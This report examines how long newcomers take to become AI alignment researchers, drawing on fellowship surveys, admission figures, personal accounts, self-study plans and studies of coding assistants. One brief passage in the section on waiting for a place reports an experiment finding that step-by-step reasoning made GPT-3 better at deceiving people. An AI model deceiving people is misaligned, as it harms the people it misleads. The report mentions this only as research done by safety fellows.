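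Holton and Yagudin also ran a survey, so the two methods can be compared. Twenty-four people answered, about 10 percent of all participants, and four of them (17 percent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Looking people up gave a figure of 8 percent. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't answer the survey, the share of all participants would be under 2 percent. Holton and Yagudin preferred the 8 percent figure, and their reasons apply just as well to surveys of MATS alumni. They didn't report when each person first published, although the same records could probably have shown it.

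LASR Labs, where small teams write a research paper over 13 weeks, has the highest published success rate. It says that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but not how many people that covers, how long they took or whether they stayed. It describes itself as a good fit for people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year, which is a reasonable guide to what it expects of participants but isn't a measurement. Pivotal lists organisations that have hired some of its 129 alumni but gives no overall rate.

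Christopher Clay, an outside researcher, compiled the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS and Pivotal, for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* About 80 percent were still working in AI safety, in line with MATS's own claim. Clay calls this a rough result. It relied partly on AI tools and quick personal judgements about what counted as AI safety, and it omits fellows who didn't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who have left the field may have had less reason to mention it.

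Clay found that many people do more than one fellowship. About 11 percent did another one afterwards, and 12 percent had done one before. For MATS the shares were 7 percent after and 15 percent before, which fits its reputation as one of the later steps. The true figures for earlier programmes are probably higher, since people are less likely to list a junior programme once they have a more prestigious one. Each fellowship adds roughly three months, plus any gap between fellowships, and a survey by the last programme alone would usually leave out this extra time.

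Clay also counted 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentored research programme. The count gives some idea of how people move between programmes, but it isn't a placement rate for SPAR, and no comparable figure is known for BlueDot's introductory courses. Data is therefore missing near the start of the path, where most people who lose interest or run out of money probably leave.

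### The years before entry

All of these programmes except AI Safety Camp mostly choose people who already have much of the necessary skill. Kidd once wrote in an online comment that MATS's ideal applicant knows the field as well as someone who has completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, a widely used introductory course, and has done technical research before, ideally as a postgraduate. MATS says it also welcomes "technical researchers" who can show research potential but have no machine learning experience, so it expects even these applicants to have some research background.

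MATS's scoring of applications also favours people who have already spent time acquiring research skills. For experimental research in summer 2026, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical execution 35 percent, and soft skills the rest. The application form records what people can do, and the alumni surveys record what they did after the programme, but the published results don't include how many years it took them to acquire their skills.

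ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Twelve of its 26 participants in May–June 2026 held or were taking PhDs, and eight came from AI safety jobs, independent research or other fellowships. Counting from the start of the course would leave out the time those eight had already spent in the field. LASR Labs has taken both undergraduates and engineers with ten years at Google, and measuring the time from entry to first job would not account for this difference in experience.

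Degrees can partly fill in the missing years. One in five respondents to the 2024 MATS survey had a PhD, but the results don't include the year or subject of those degrees. Nearly all the time spent on a recent machine learning doctorate would count towards becoming an alignment researcher. It is harder to say how much of a chemistry doctorate finished ten years ago should count, and no formula would settle it.

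Selection also makes it hard to tell how much a programme speeds people up. If MATS admits people who were about to succeed anyway, its alumni will do well even if the programme adds little. The natural comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place. There seem to be plenty of them, since Kidd has written that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. No published survey has followed them. If many were doing alignment research a year later, newcomers could worry less about getting into any one programme, and a fellowship would seem to save less time than its alumni believe.

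Asking alumni when they began studying seriously, produced their first result and started their first paid research job would help with the rest. The order in which they attended programmes matters too. One respondent to the 2024 survey attended MATS in 2023 and took ARENA's technical course afterwards. Given the choice again, they would have waited until 2024 to attend MATS, when they had more machine learning skill. Waiting would have made their fellowship look more effective and their time from entry to competence look shorter, even though they would have started learning at the same time.

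## What newcomers report, including time spent waiting

Newcomers' own accounts, some from people who gave up, cover the years that alumni surveys leave out, including months when nobody was paying or supervising them.

### Four years without a research job

*I'm leaving AI alignment* gives an unusually detailed timeline of an attempt that failed. The writer finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 with very good grades. In April 2016 he became a research student at Kagoshima University in southern Japan, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. He also spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation.

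He didn't get one, and in April 2017 he took a part-time job to support himself. In his free time he began programming a planning algorithm, hoping it would persuade BERI, a nonprofit that supports work on existential risk, to hire him. He then spent a few months helping other people earn money for charitable causes. Later in 2018 he applied to Ought, a research nonprofit, which turned him down, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

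In December 2018 he left his part-time job because the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had agreed to fund him. The money covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. By February 2019 he had written another program related to Ought's. From June he read series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish and discuss their work, and described 23 possible projects. He chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, adapted existing code and ran experiments.

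Christiano did not continue the funding, and two charitable funds rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp offered him a place in Toronto for the spring of 2020 and picked his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find money to live on during the camp. He left the field soon afterwards.

He first attributed his failure mainly to weak foundations. He knew more than most young alignment researchers about making good software, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, and months of funded study had not been enough for him to catch up. He thought his biggest strategic mistake was aiming for results and a job from the beginning, and that if he had studied machine learning from 2016 to 2018, he would have produced results much faster once he had funding.

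By December 2020 he was less sure. He wrote that learning through projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area instead of starting from scratch in a new one each time. He also wondered whether he should have worked on programming languages, which already interested him, instead of the subject that seemed most relevant to alignment.

When a reader asked what could have made the difference, he described a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call in early 2016. He later added that this mentor should have told him to forget about projects and jobs and study AI for a year or two. So even with good guidance, the path he imagined included that much study before any serious research.

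His explanations are plausible but impossible to check. He also blamed poor use of time and living far from other researchers, and all these problems made each other worse. He needed money to get results but couldn't get money without results and contacts. Each job application took him away from research for up to a week.

It can also be hard to tell when an attempt has ended. One person who replied to him became interested in the subject in the late 1990s, had mostly given up by 2005, worked as a software engineer, and returned to alignment research in 2017 as an unpaid hobby. A survey in 2010 would have counted this person among those who had left.

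### People who got in quickly

Several more recent accounts describe much faster progress. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes an applicant who had no machine learning on their résumé and had studied very little AI safety, but won a MATS place with OpenAI's safety team in summer 2026. They had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science in three years, had written or co-written three papers on mathematics and automated planning, and were working as a software engineering intern at a well-known technology company. According to The Cognitive Revolution, applicants in practice need some tangible research output to get into MATS, and this applicant had plenty from other subjects.

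*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* describes how a second applicant, yeedrag (2025), applied to seven programmes and got offers from three (SPAR and two in-person fellowships, ERA and Astra). yeedrag already had a first-author paper from a research project in the first year of university, and had spent a summer at an insurance company doing red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). yeedrag chose Astra partly to return to Constellation, the centre that runs it, and so was not completely new to the field.

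Both accounts end with the offer of a fellowship. They show that a graduate with strong technical skills can find a mentor quickly, but not how soon that graduate will produce anything useful.

In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) describes taking a sabbatical in 2025 to learn AI safety and completing, by mid-June, at least three pieces of work that seemed useful, as well as several projects that failed. That is less than six months from full-time study to a first result, although the assessment that the work was useful is BorisTheBrave's own. People who take sabbaticals have usually spent years in another job, and the six months don't include what they learned there.

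The two fellowship applicants had a record of finished research, unlike the writer who left in 2020. He could program well, but he had only a bachelor's degree and few results to show. Timing also explains part of the difference. He could not have applied in 2016 for the kind of place they both won, because MATS did not exist until late 2021.

Strong engineering skills don't guarantee a quick move either. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* is by someone with several years of experience as a senior software developer who, at the start of 2022, planned to become a research engineer at an AI lab in about six months. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and that summer the writer emigrated while trying to study a new field in a second language. In 2023 they spent 453 hours over 10 to 12 months on one risky project. It led to a conference workshop paper, but they thought the team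 should have published what it had much earlier. A later evaluation that took about three weeks to build won a bounty from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which they considered more significant than taking part in MATS or ARENA.

This engineer's advice partly contradicts that of the writer who left in 2020. The engineer regretted spending too much time on theory and reading, while the writer regretted starting projects before studying enough. Both may be right about themselves, since the engineer could already build things and the writer had gaps in the basics. But a newcomer who read only one account could easily take the wrong lesson from it.

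There are too few histories for an average to mean much. Some people got a fellowship place or a first result within months, and others still had no research job after years. These histories can't show how common either outcome is, because people choose whether to publish their stories. Somebody who studied for two months, lost interest and went back to their old job probably wouldn't write about it.

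### Experienced professionals changing career

The story of an eight-month hiring process comes from interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals who were making a serious effort to enter AI safety, and with seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for about 15 years on average, and some for more than 30, in fields such as law, health care, government and technology.

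Most said they had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring. The candidate with the eight-month process said it required more than a higher-level job would in another industry. Seven of the professionals no longer felt able to keep investing in the change, and five had begun building something of their own instead. Three had received a career grant or a paid fellowship.

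Most of these people came to the interviewers through an earlier article about problems with hiring in the field, which probably attracted those with bad experiences. The interviewers also did not separate people who had found work from those still looking, for whom "hundreds of hours" is only the total so far.

Many of the professionals wanted to work in operations, communications, policy or management, so their experience is weak evidence of how long it takes to learn research. It is better evidence of how long it takes to get hired, since researchers apply to many of the same employers and face the same crowded applicant pools. Researchers can, however, show an employer a paper or some code, while people outside the field have a harder time proving that they would run its organisations well.

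The operations director at MATS, a former urban planning consultant hired in June 2025, kept the most detailed record. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), he reports spending about 740 hours on his career change between late 2023 and the end of 2024. He spent about 120 of those hours on courses, 80 on job applications, over 130 on conferences and one-to-one conversations, and only 15 on reading papers. He then applied for another 27 jobs in the first four months of 2025, and had received 50 rejections by the time he succeeded.

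He writes that he had the core skills he offered MATS before he began his search, and that they did not substantially improve during it. By that measure, he was competent from the start and spent almost none of the time before his new job becoming competent. Some of that time was useful preparation, because he learned how the field works and met people who could recommend him. A researcher with a strong record in another science could be in the same position, but most newcomers to research are still improving their skills while they look for a place.

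Other accounts from outside research vary just as much. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes a software engineer who got an operations job in AI policy within three months. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* describes someone who had treated paid work "like a side project" for six months and was still only hopeful of being paid for work in the field. In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a former developer took a master's degree to move into policy, then applied for jobs for about a year without getting an interview, even though people who knew the field kept saying the applicant sounded "super-qualified".

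### Waiting for a place

For someone who can already do the work, waiting for a job or fellowship is lost time, and dating their competence from the day they get one makes them look slower than they were. Someone who still lacks the necessary skills may need those months anyway.

Even a successful application involves months of waiting. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS took applications until 18 January and announced its decisions between mid-March and early April, and fellows started in June. Rejected applicants could reapply by 7 June for the autumn programme, which began on 28 September, more than eight months after the first deadline. MATS (2026) added the autumn round as part of a move to three fellowships a year, so rejected applicants now wait less time for another chance. The job search may add a further delay after the programme, especially for fellows who follow the advice in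 *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* not to apply for jobs during it.

The applications take far less time than the waiting. yeedrag spent about 60 hours applying to all seven programmes, including 22 on MATS and three and a half on ERA. The MATS applicant who joined OpenAI's safety team spent 35 to 40 hours on that one application, more than half of them on answers to mentors' questions, and thought that about 24 would have been enough. Sixty hours is a week and a half of full-time work, so applicants could spend most of the wait doing something else, if they can afford to.

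Most applicants wait and then don't get a place. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), a page of the unsigned analysis that also contained the 2025 alumni survey, gives the admission figures for summer 2026. MATS's own *Summer 2026* page gives matching totals of 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

| Stage reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
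| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

These totals include people who wanted to work on policy. Among those interested in experimental research, 107 of 1,683 received an offer (6.4 percent), and among those interested in theory, 36 of 687 did (5.2 percent). Some people chose both.

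Competition was much weaker a few years ago. MATS staff say the programme accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports that, more recently, completed applications rose from 1,296 in one round to 2,210 in the next. Unless the extra applicants were all weak, someone of a given ability should now expect more rejections than in 2022. Time estimates based on people who entered the field then may therefore be too low for today's newcomers.

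### What a rejection means

Rejection may be weak evidence about a person's ability, because programmes seem to struggle to judge applicants accurately. The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions describes selection from applications as "fundamentally noisy". Over three rounds, scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them during the programme. Information from the applications explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round.

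These results cover only people who were admitted. Those people differ less from one another than the whole applicant pool does, so applications may separate strong candidates from weak ones better than the low percentages suggest. But the 63 people on the waiting list in summer 2026 had also impressed at least one mentor, and some of them were probably as capable as some of the 126 who received offers.

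Individual cases fit this pattern. yeedrag scored 600 out of 600 on the MATS coding test and did not get an offer, while the applicant who joined OpenAI's safety team scored 435 out of 600 on a different test in a later round. Astra and an OpenAI fellowship had already rejected that applicant, and eight of the nine mentors or teams they applied to at MATS said no. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project because of a misunderstanding about its selection process, then reversed the decision after two mentors asked what had happened. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an applicant with some machine learning research experience asks why every programme has turned them down. One reply is from someone who advises major technology organisations on AI safety and has had the same result.

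Chance alone could add months to the wait for a fellowship. Suppose 100 equally good people can already do useful research, and each has a one in four chance of getting a place in any round. With three rounds a year, 25 get in at the first attempt, about 19 at the second and 14 at the third, while the other 42 are still waiting. Anyone who measured competence by fellowship places would wrongly conclude that some of these people had learned much faster than others.

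Real applicants can try several programmes at once, which shortens the wait, and their chances change as they gain experience. About a quarter of MATS applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. Their results suggest that some had improved, although weaker applicants may also have been less likely to try again. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the final stage, and mentors were then about 1.8 times as likely to list them (25.9 percent against 14.6 percent). These counts, which come from the analysis itself, don't support its conclusion that most of the advantage arose in the early stages of selection.

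How much people improve while they wait depends on what they do. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes its writer's full-time move into AI safety, which began in March 2025. The writer prioritized applications for about seven months, came to think that this was practice at "signaling competence rather than actually being competent", and began offering free help to existing projects instead. Several readers pointed out that this only works for people with savings or other support. Someone who needs a salary may have to do unpaid research in the evenings, and then the same amount of practice takes many more months.

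Newcomers can get a first result while they wait. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a fellow recalls arriving at a programme before the mentor's projects were ready. While waiting, the writer and another fellow tested whether asking GPT-3, an early language model, to reason step by step made it better at deceiving people. They found that it did, and wrote up the result in a day or two. Their mentor asked them not to publish it, in case it helped make AI systems more capable. A survey of publications would therefore date their first result too late.

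## How long the technical skills take to learn

The newcomers who entered the field quickly mostly had strong technical skills before they turned to AI safety, while the writer who left after four years was on his third attempt at learning the basics of machine learning. Empirical researchers need to know some mathematics and machine learning, and be able to program, run experiments and reproduce other people's results. Estimates of how long this takes to learn range from a few weeks to more than two years, mainly because they differ in how much the learner knows at the start and is expected to know by the end.

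### What an empirical researcher needs to know

In *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, Nanda and Smith list the minimum prerequisites for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Newcomers need a deep understanding of linear algebra, basic probability, and enough calculus to understand how training adjusts a neural network. They also need basic Python and some PyTorch, a code library for building neural networks. One early goal is to fit a straight line to data on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

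The most demanding item is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Nanda and Smith recommend writing a working version of GPT-2, an early language model, by filling in a template with automated tests. They think anyone who can do this without copying basically understands transformers.

Nanda and Smith wrote the guide because people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". A physics graduate would already know nearly all the mathematics on the list. Someone who last studied mathematics at school would have to learn most of it, and the guide doesn't include an estimate of how long that would take.

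Research also takes practical skills that are harder to list, such as renting computing power, keeping track of versions of the code, and working out whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a bug.

### A plan of 700 to 1,400 hours

*Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, from about 2022, is a seven-level self-study plan for people starting with no technical background.

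| Level | Subject | What the learner should be able to do by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI safety fundamentals | Explain the main arguments about risks from advanced AI and decide whether to continue |
| 2 | Software engineering | Program in Python as well as someone who has taken an introductory university course |
| 3 | Machine learning | Follow the underlying mathematics and train a simple neural network |
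| 4 | Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) | Write core algorithms from scratch and finish one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each |
| 5 | Understanding transformers | Write a model such as GPT-2 from scratch and check it against the original |
| 6 | Reimplementing papers | Reproduce the main contribution of at least five research papers |
| 7 | Original experiments | Think of research questions, test them and share the results |

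Only Level 1 covers AI safety itself, although the author expects learners to keep returning to it.

The author's "very rough estimate" is that each level should take at least 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 in all. That comes to 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week, or about four to eight at 40. Learners spend about half the time reading or watching lectures and half building and testing things, with more reading early on and more building later.

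The hours are a rough estimate, since the plan gives every level the same number and an introductory Python course is unlikely to take as long as a piece of original research. The author was not yet a research engineer and had not done everything in the plan, which draws on other career guides and on conversations with people in the field. The plan has better support for including Level 6 than for the hours it assigns to it. Researchers and engineers at most of the organisations then doing empirical AI safety work all told the author that reproducing recent papers efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate and good practice for the job.

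The author first wrote that someone at Level 6 should be able to reproduce a paper in 10 to 20 hours. Five papers would take 50 to 100 hours, which fits easily within the level. But a reader pointed to a reproduction that had taken 220 hours, and to DeepMind's interest in engineers who could reproduce a paper in a few hundred hours. The author replied that the 10-to-20-hour figure was mostly invented and probably too low, and deleted it.

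The estimate for the level stayed at 100 to 200 hours. If each of the five papers took 220 hours, Level 6 alone would take 1,100 hours and the whole plan 1,700 to 2,300, or more than three years at ten hours a week. That is a pessimistic case, because the 220 hours were spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Experiments in that field are often slow and unreliable. As the author pointed out, testing a new training method also takes much longer than analysing a model that somebody else has trained. The time also depends on whether the learner rewrites only the central code or tries to reproduce every result.

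Many people can skip part of the plan. The reader who questioned the 10 to 20 hours had finished Level 2 some years earlier and was working on three other areas at once. A computer science graduate might need little of Levels 2 and 3, which would save 200 to 400 hours.

Finishing Level 7 means reaching a first result. The author considers people "pretty damn employable" at the end of Level 6, but employers MATS later interviewed wanted more independence than that. The author also warns that people who follow the guide alone may well fail for lack of support, even if they have the ability.

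### Starting research after a month

Nanda's 2025 plan for interpretability moves people into research much sooner. An earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommended spending at least a third of the time writing code and experimenting with models rather than only reading papers. The 2025 version also sets a limit of one month on the basics, after which learners should start research whether or not they feel ready.

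Nanda means a full working month of about 200 hours, or 20 weeks at ten hours a week. In that time the learner writes a simple transformer, learns to use the field's standard techniques on a small model, and reads at least one paper closely.

For the next two to four weeks, the learner does throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. A typical project is to repeat a published experiment on a newer model to see whether the result still holds. Nanda advises against worrying about originality or a polished write-up at this point.

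In the third stage, which has no fixed length, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they review what happened and switch projects unless the current one is going very well. A project that continues for several sprints can grow into a full piece of research.

Nanda's month is meant for people who already know basic Python and introductory machine learning, which narrows the gap between the two plans. Someone starting from nothing would first need roughly Levels 2 and 3 of *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, which take 200 to 400 hours. With Nanda's 200 hours, they would spend 400 to 600 hours before their first small research project. Someone who took the seven levels in order would spend 600 to 1,200 hours before starting original experiments.

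Nanda's route is still shorter because people find out what they need to know by working on a project. Someone who gets stuck on some mathematics can take half a day to learn it, and can ignore topics that never come up. They also practise running experiments while they fill these gaps.

This does much less to help newcomers develop research taste quickly. Nanda sorts research skills by how soon learners find out whether they did something well. They may find out within minutes that their code is faulty, and within days that an explanation is unclear. It takes weeks to see whether they were right to continue with a project, and often months to see whether the original idea was any good.

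Beginners who start early get the first of these lessons sooner, but each one still takes months. Nanda suggests that beginners who have no mentor to give them a problem extend an existing paper. He also warns that beginners often become convinced of their own ideas well before they can recognise a bad one.

A month of basics may not be enough outside interpretability, which Nanda considers unusually easy to learn alone because it has good teaching materials, needs little computing power and gives quick results. A newcomer whose experiments each take days to run would probably learn more slowly.

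### Intensive courses

ARENA runs the best-known intensive course. Its autumn 2026 session lasted from 5 October to 6 November. An optional first week covered the basics of neural networks. Participants then spent one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on testing what AI models can do, and one on a project. On most days in the early weeks, they worked through programming exercises in pairs.

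Applicants to ARENA have to program well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. Those admitted prepare for about eight hours before the course. ARENA pays for travel, food and housing but doesn't pay a salary, so participants with jobs need five weeks of leave or enough savings to replace their income.

At 40 hours a week, the course takes 160 to 200 hours. It covers much of Levels 4 and 5 of the self-study plan, along with other material. Those two levels would take someone studying alone 200 to 400 hours. The course is probably faster partly because teaching assistants can save participants from spending a whole evening on one error, and partly because people who pass a coding test and an interview are likely to learn faster than the average reader of an online guide.

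The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays in cities across Asia and the Pacific, so that participants can keep their jobs or continue their degrees. If each session lasted eight hours, they would spend 112 hours in class, compared with 160 to 200 at ARENA, so they would have to cover less material or also study at home.

TARA reports that 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 got a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. The time limit makes this figure useful, but the group is small, and TARA doesn't say how many of the nine got jobs rather than fellowships, which are another stage of training.

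Five weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for someone who can already program to learn the field's main technical tools, but it is far too short for a beginner. One working research engineer tells newcomers to expect about a year, including the job hunt. That is compatible with the seven-level plan's four to eight months of full-time study, as long as the learner can afford to study full-time and finds work fairly quickly.

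### What coding assistants change

AI coding assistants can now easily do most of the exercises in these plans. A learner who would once have spent a week getting a small transformer to work can do it in an afternoon, and Nanda attributes much of the early 2025 fellows' strength to better AI models.

Experiments with students confirm that assistants help beginners produce better code. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), two groups of students took turns using ChatGPT on two assignments, and the group using it got higher marks each time. But the marks were for the code, and a newcomer who wants to do research also has to understand it.

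In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave first-year computer science students three short programming tasks and analysed the results of 55 of them. Students with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on the tasks, compared with 69 percent for those who could only search the web. When they answered questions about the tasks 48 hours later, the ChatGPT group scored 39 percent and the other group 52 percent. This gap was almost as large immediately after the tasks, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less rather than forgotten faster.

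Not every study has found this. Bergh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which beginners with an AI tool wrote better code than those without one and remembered about as much a week later.

Experienced programmers can also learn less when they use AI for unfamiliar work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a Python library none had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. More than half of the developers had been coding for at least seven years, so their situation was closer to that of an engineer learning the tools of alignment research than to that of a beginner taking a first course.

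Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They then scored 50 percent on a quiz taken without AI, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors. Developers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which was probably good practice.

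How the developers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| How they used the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

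The seven developers who asked only about concepts did nearly as well on the quiz as the average developer without AI, and finished about three minutes sooner. This is encouraging, but the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning the library.

*Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan that is better evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn. Novices worked under one of three rules about using AI, then had to fix a difficult bug without it. Eighteen of the 26 who had worked without AI succeeded, compared with 16 of the 26 who could use it only after explaining what they intended to do and 6 of the 26 who could use it freely.

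Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025 and compared their practice records with entry to major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI alongside their own practice and excluding those who use it as a replacement. Yao could not assign people to one kind of use or the other, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. However, it covers years of practice instead of an afternoon.

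*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a wider overview, similarly reports that capable beginners get faster with AI, while struggling ones often overestimate how well they did. It cites a review of 58 studies of AI in programming education, about two-thirds of which found that students who relied too much on AI learned only superficially.

None of this work gives a good estimate of how many of the 700 to 1,400 hours an assistant could save. The experiments lasted hours or days, and none of the participants were learning alignment research. Some experiments used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o in Shen and Tamkin's study. Newer assistants make fewer mistakes, but they make it easier to finish a task without thinking. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with AI agents, which need fewer instructions from the user.

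In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less well. With the agent, weaker programmers produced code as accurate as stronger programmers did, but understood it less well.

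Coding agents have made working code a poorer sign of competence than it was in 2022. Reproducing a paper used to show that an applicant could read it, write the code and find the errors. An applicant who reproduces one with an agent may have done very little of this, and the hours it took are now weak evidence of their skill.

### Code that nobody has checked

Poor understanding is a particular problem in research because a bug can be mistaken for a discovery. Nanda gives the example of open AI models that expect conversations in slightly different formats. A researcher who uses the wrong format may make the model's answers slightly worse without noticing, then report the effect as a finding about the model. An experienced researcher would know to check the format, but a beginner whose assistant wrote the code may not know there is a choice.

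Many programmers don't read AI-written code closely. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and all but one had accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Programmers also accept buggy code from colleagues and write plenty of it themselves, so this doesn't show that AI made their work worse overall.

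Researchers who write code seem to be no more careful. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described a task they had done with AI. Just over half mentioned running the code to see whether it worked. Only 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent said another person had reviewed the code, though some researchers may have made checks they didn't mention.

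Beginners may be more likely to accept bad code. According to *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), earlier research found that novices are less able to judge AI-written code and more likely to accept it without understanding it. O'Brien and colleagues, however, found that researchers' ways of checking code varied little with experience, though less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. When two people both check code by running it and looking at the output, the more experienced one is more likely to notice an implausible number.

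Nanda advises using AI heavily for research code but not for learning exercises. On ARENA's exercises, he says learners should treat a chatbot as a tutor and never paste in its code. If an assistant wrote most of an important experiment, he recommends writing it again by hand before publishing. Rewriting it uses up some of the time the assistant saved, and only someone who has learned to write the experiment without help can do it.

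## How long it takes to find and digest the literature

Newcomers can learn machine learning from textbooks and well-tested courses. The ideas specific to alignment are newer and less organised, so people spend time finding out what exists and what is worth reading (search time) as well as understanding it (digestion time). No known study has measured either. The evidence comes from surveys and interviews about what people find difficult, the published hours of introductory courses, and one large review whose makers said roughly how long they spent.

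### Where alignment research appears

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual list of work in the field. The reviewers went through papers on arXiv, where researchers post work without waiting for peer review, and every post on the AI Alignment Forum. They also checked posts about AI on LessWrong, other people's collections of links, conference pages and a year of Twitter. The review still mostly leaves out tweets, chat servers and the Google documents that researchers share privately.

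The finished list has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20 percent a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. If an experienced team could miss that much the year before, a newcomer searching alone will probably miss more.

Reading 800 links at an hour each would take 20 weeks of full-time work, and the links cover only one year. Nobody needs to read them all. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, or about 140 hours for around 70 research agendas, probably not counting the time they spent collecting links. They describe the result as both shallow and too long to read.

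Searching is harder because people use different words for the same thing. Some academics write about "steerability" where others would write "alignment", so the reviewers had to search for both. Important work also appears outside papers. OpenAI now puts much of its public safety research in the 60-page "system cards" that accompany its models, which a newcomer looking for papers could easily miss.

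### Research debt

Even with a perfect reading list, a newcomer would need a long time to understand the material, partly because of how researchers write. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, compare the problem to the debt that programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave the mess for later. When researchers publish an idea without explaining it well, every later reader has to work out the missing explanation.

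Olah and Carter call the effort of getting an idea across "interpretive labor". The writer can do more of it or leave more to the reader. If the writer spends *a* hours explaining an idea and each of *N* readers spends *b* hours understanding it, together they spend *a* + *bN* hours. With many readers, even a small reduction in *b* saves a lot of time. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second would save nearly 30 hours in total.

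Few alignment posts have that many readers, but the calculation works with smaller numbers. Suppose a researcher spends ten extra hours improving a post and saves 300 readers half an hour each. The readers save 150 hours in total, but the researcher loses ten hours that could have gone into a new result. Olah and Carter think this is the main reason good researchers don't spend more time explaining. Other researchers also don't treat explanation as a real contribution, so people who want to specialise in it lack a career path.

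The amount to read grows with the field. In a group where everyone has to understand everyone else, each person writes one explanation but has to read all the others. Eventually there is too much to read, and people specialise. An established researcher can safely ignore most of the 800 links, but a newcomer hasn't specialised yet and doesn't know which ones to ignore.

The essay describes four kinds of research debt, which *Distillation and pedagogy* quotes in full:

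- poor exposition, where nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea;
- undigested ideas, which are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies or language for them;
- bad abstractions and notation, which people keep using because they came first;
- noise, meaning more papers than anyone can filter.

Noise adds to search time and the other three add to digestion time, but they make each other worse. When a paper is badly explained, a reader may have to struggle with it just to find out whether it is worth reading. Search and digestion also overlap because, as *AwesomeLit* (2026) points out, people new to a topic learn about it as they search. A newcomer who spends an afternoon rejecting ten papers may come away with a much better idea of what the field is about.

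Olah and Carter wrote about research in general, with mathematics as their main example, and didn't estimate how many hours people lose to research debt. It probably slows newcomers less in interpretability, which has good teaching materials, than in the conceptual work that Connectors take so long to learn.

Newcomers often write summaries of what they read, which is good practice and may help the next reader. But Olah and Carter doubt that people without deep understanding can do much to reduce research debt, because explaining an idea well can take as much effort and insight as discovering it.

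### What recent entrants found hard

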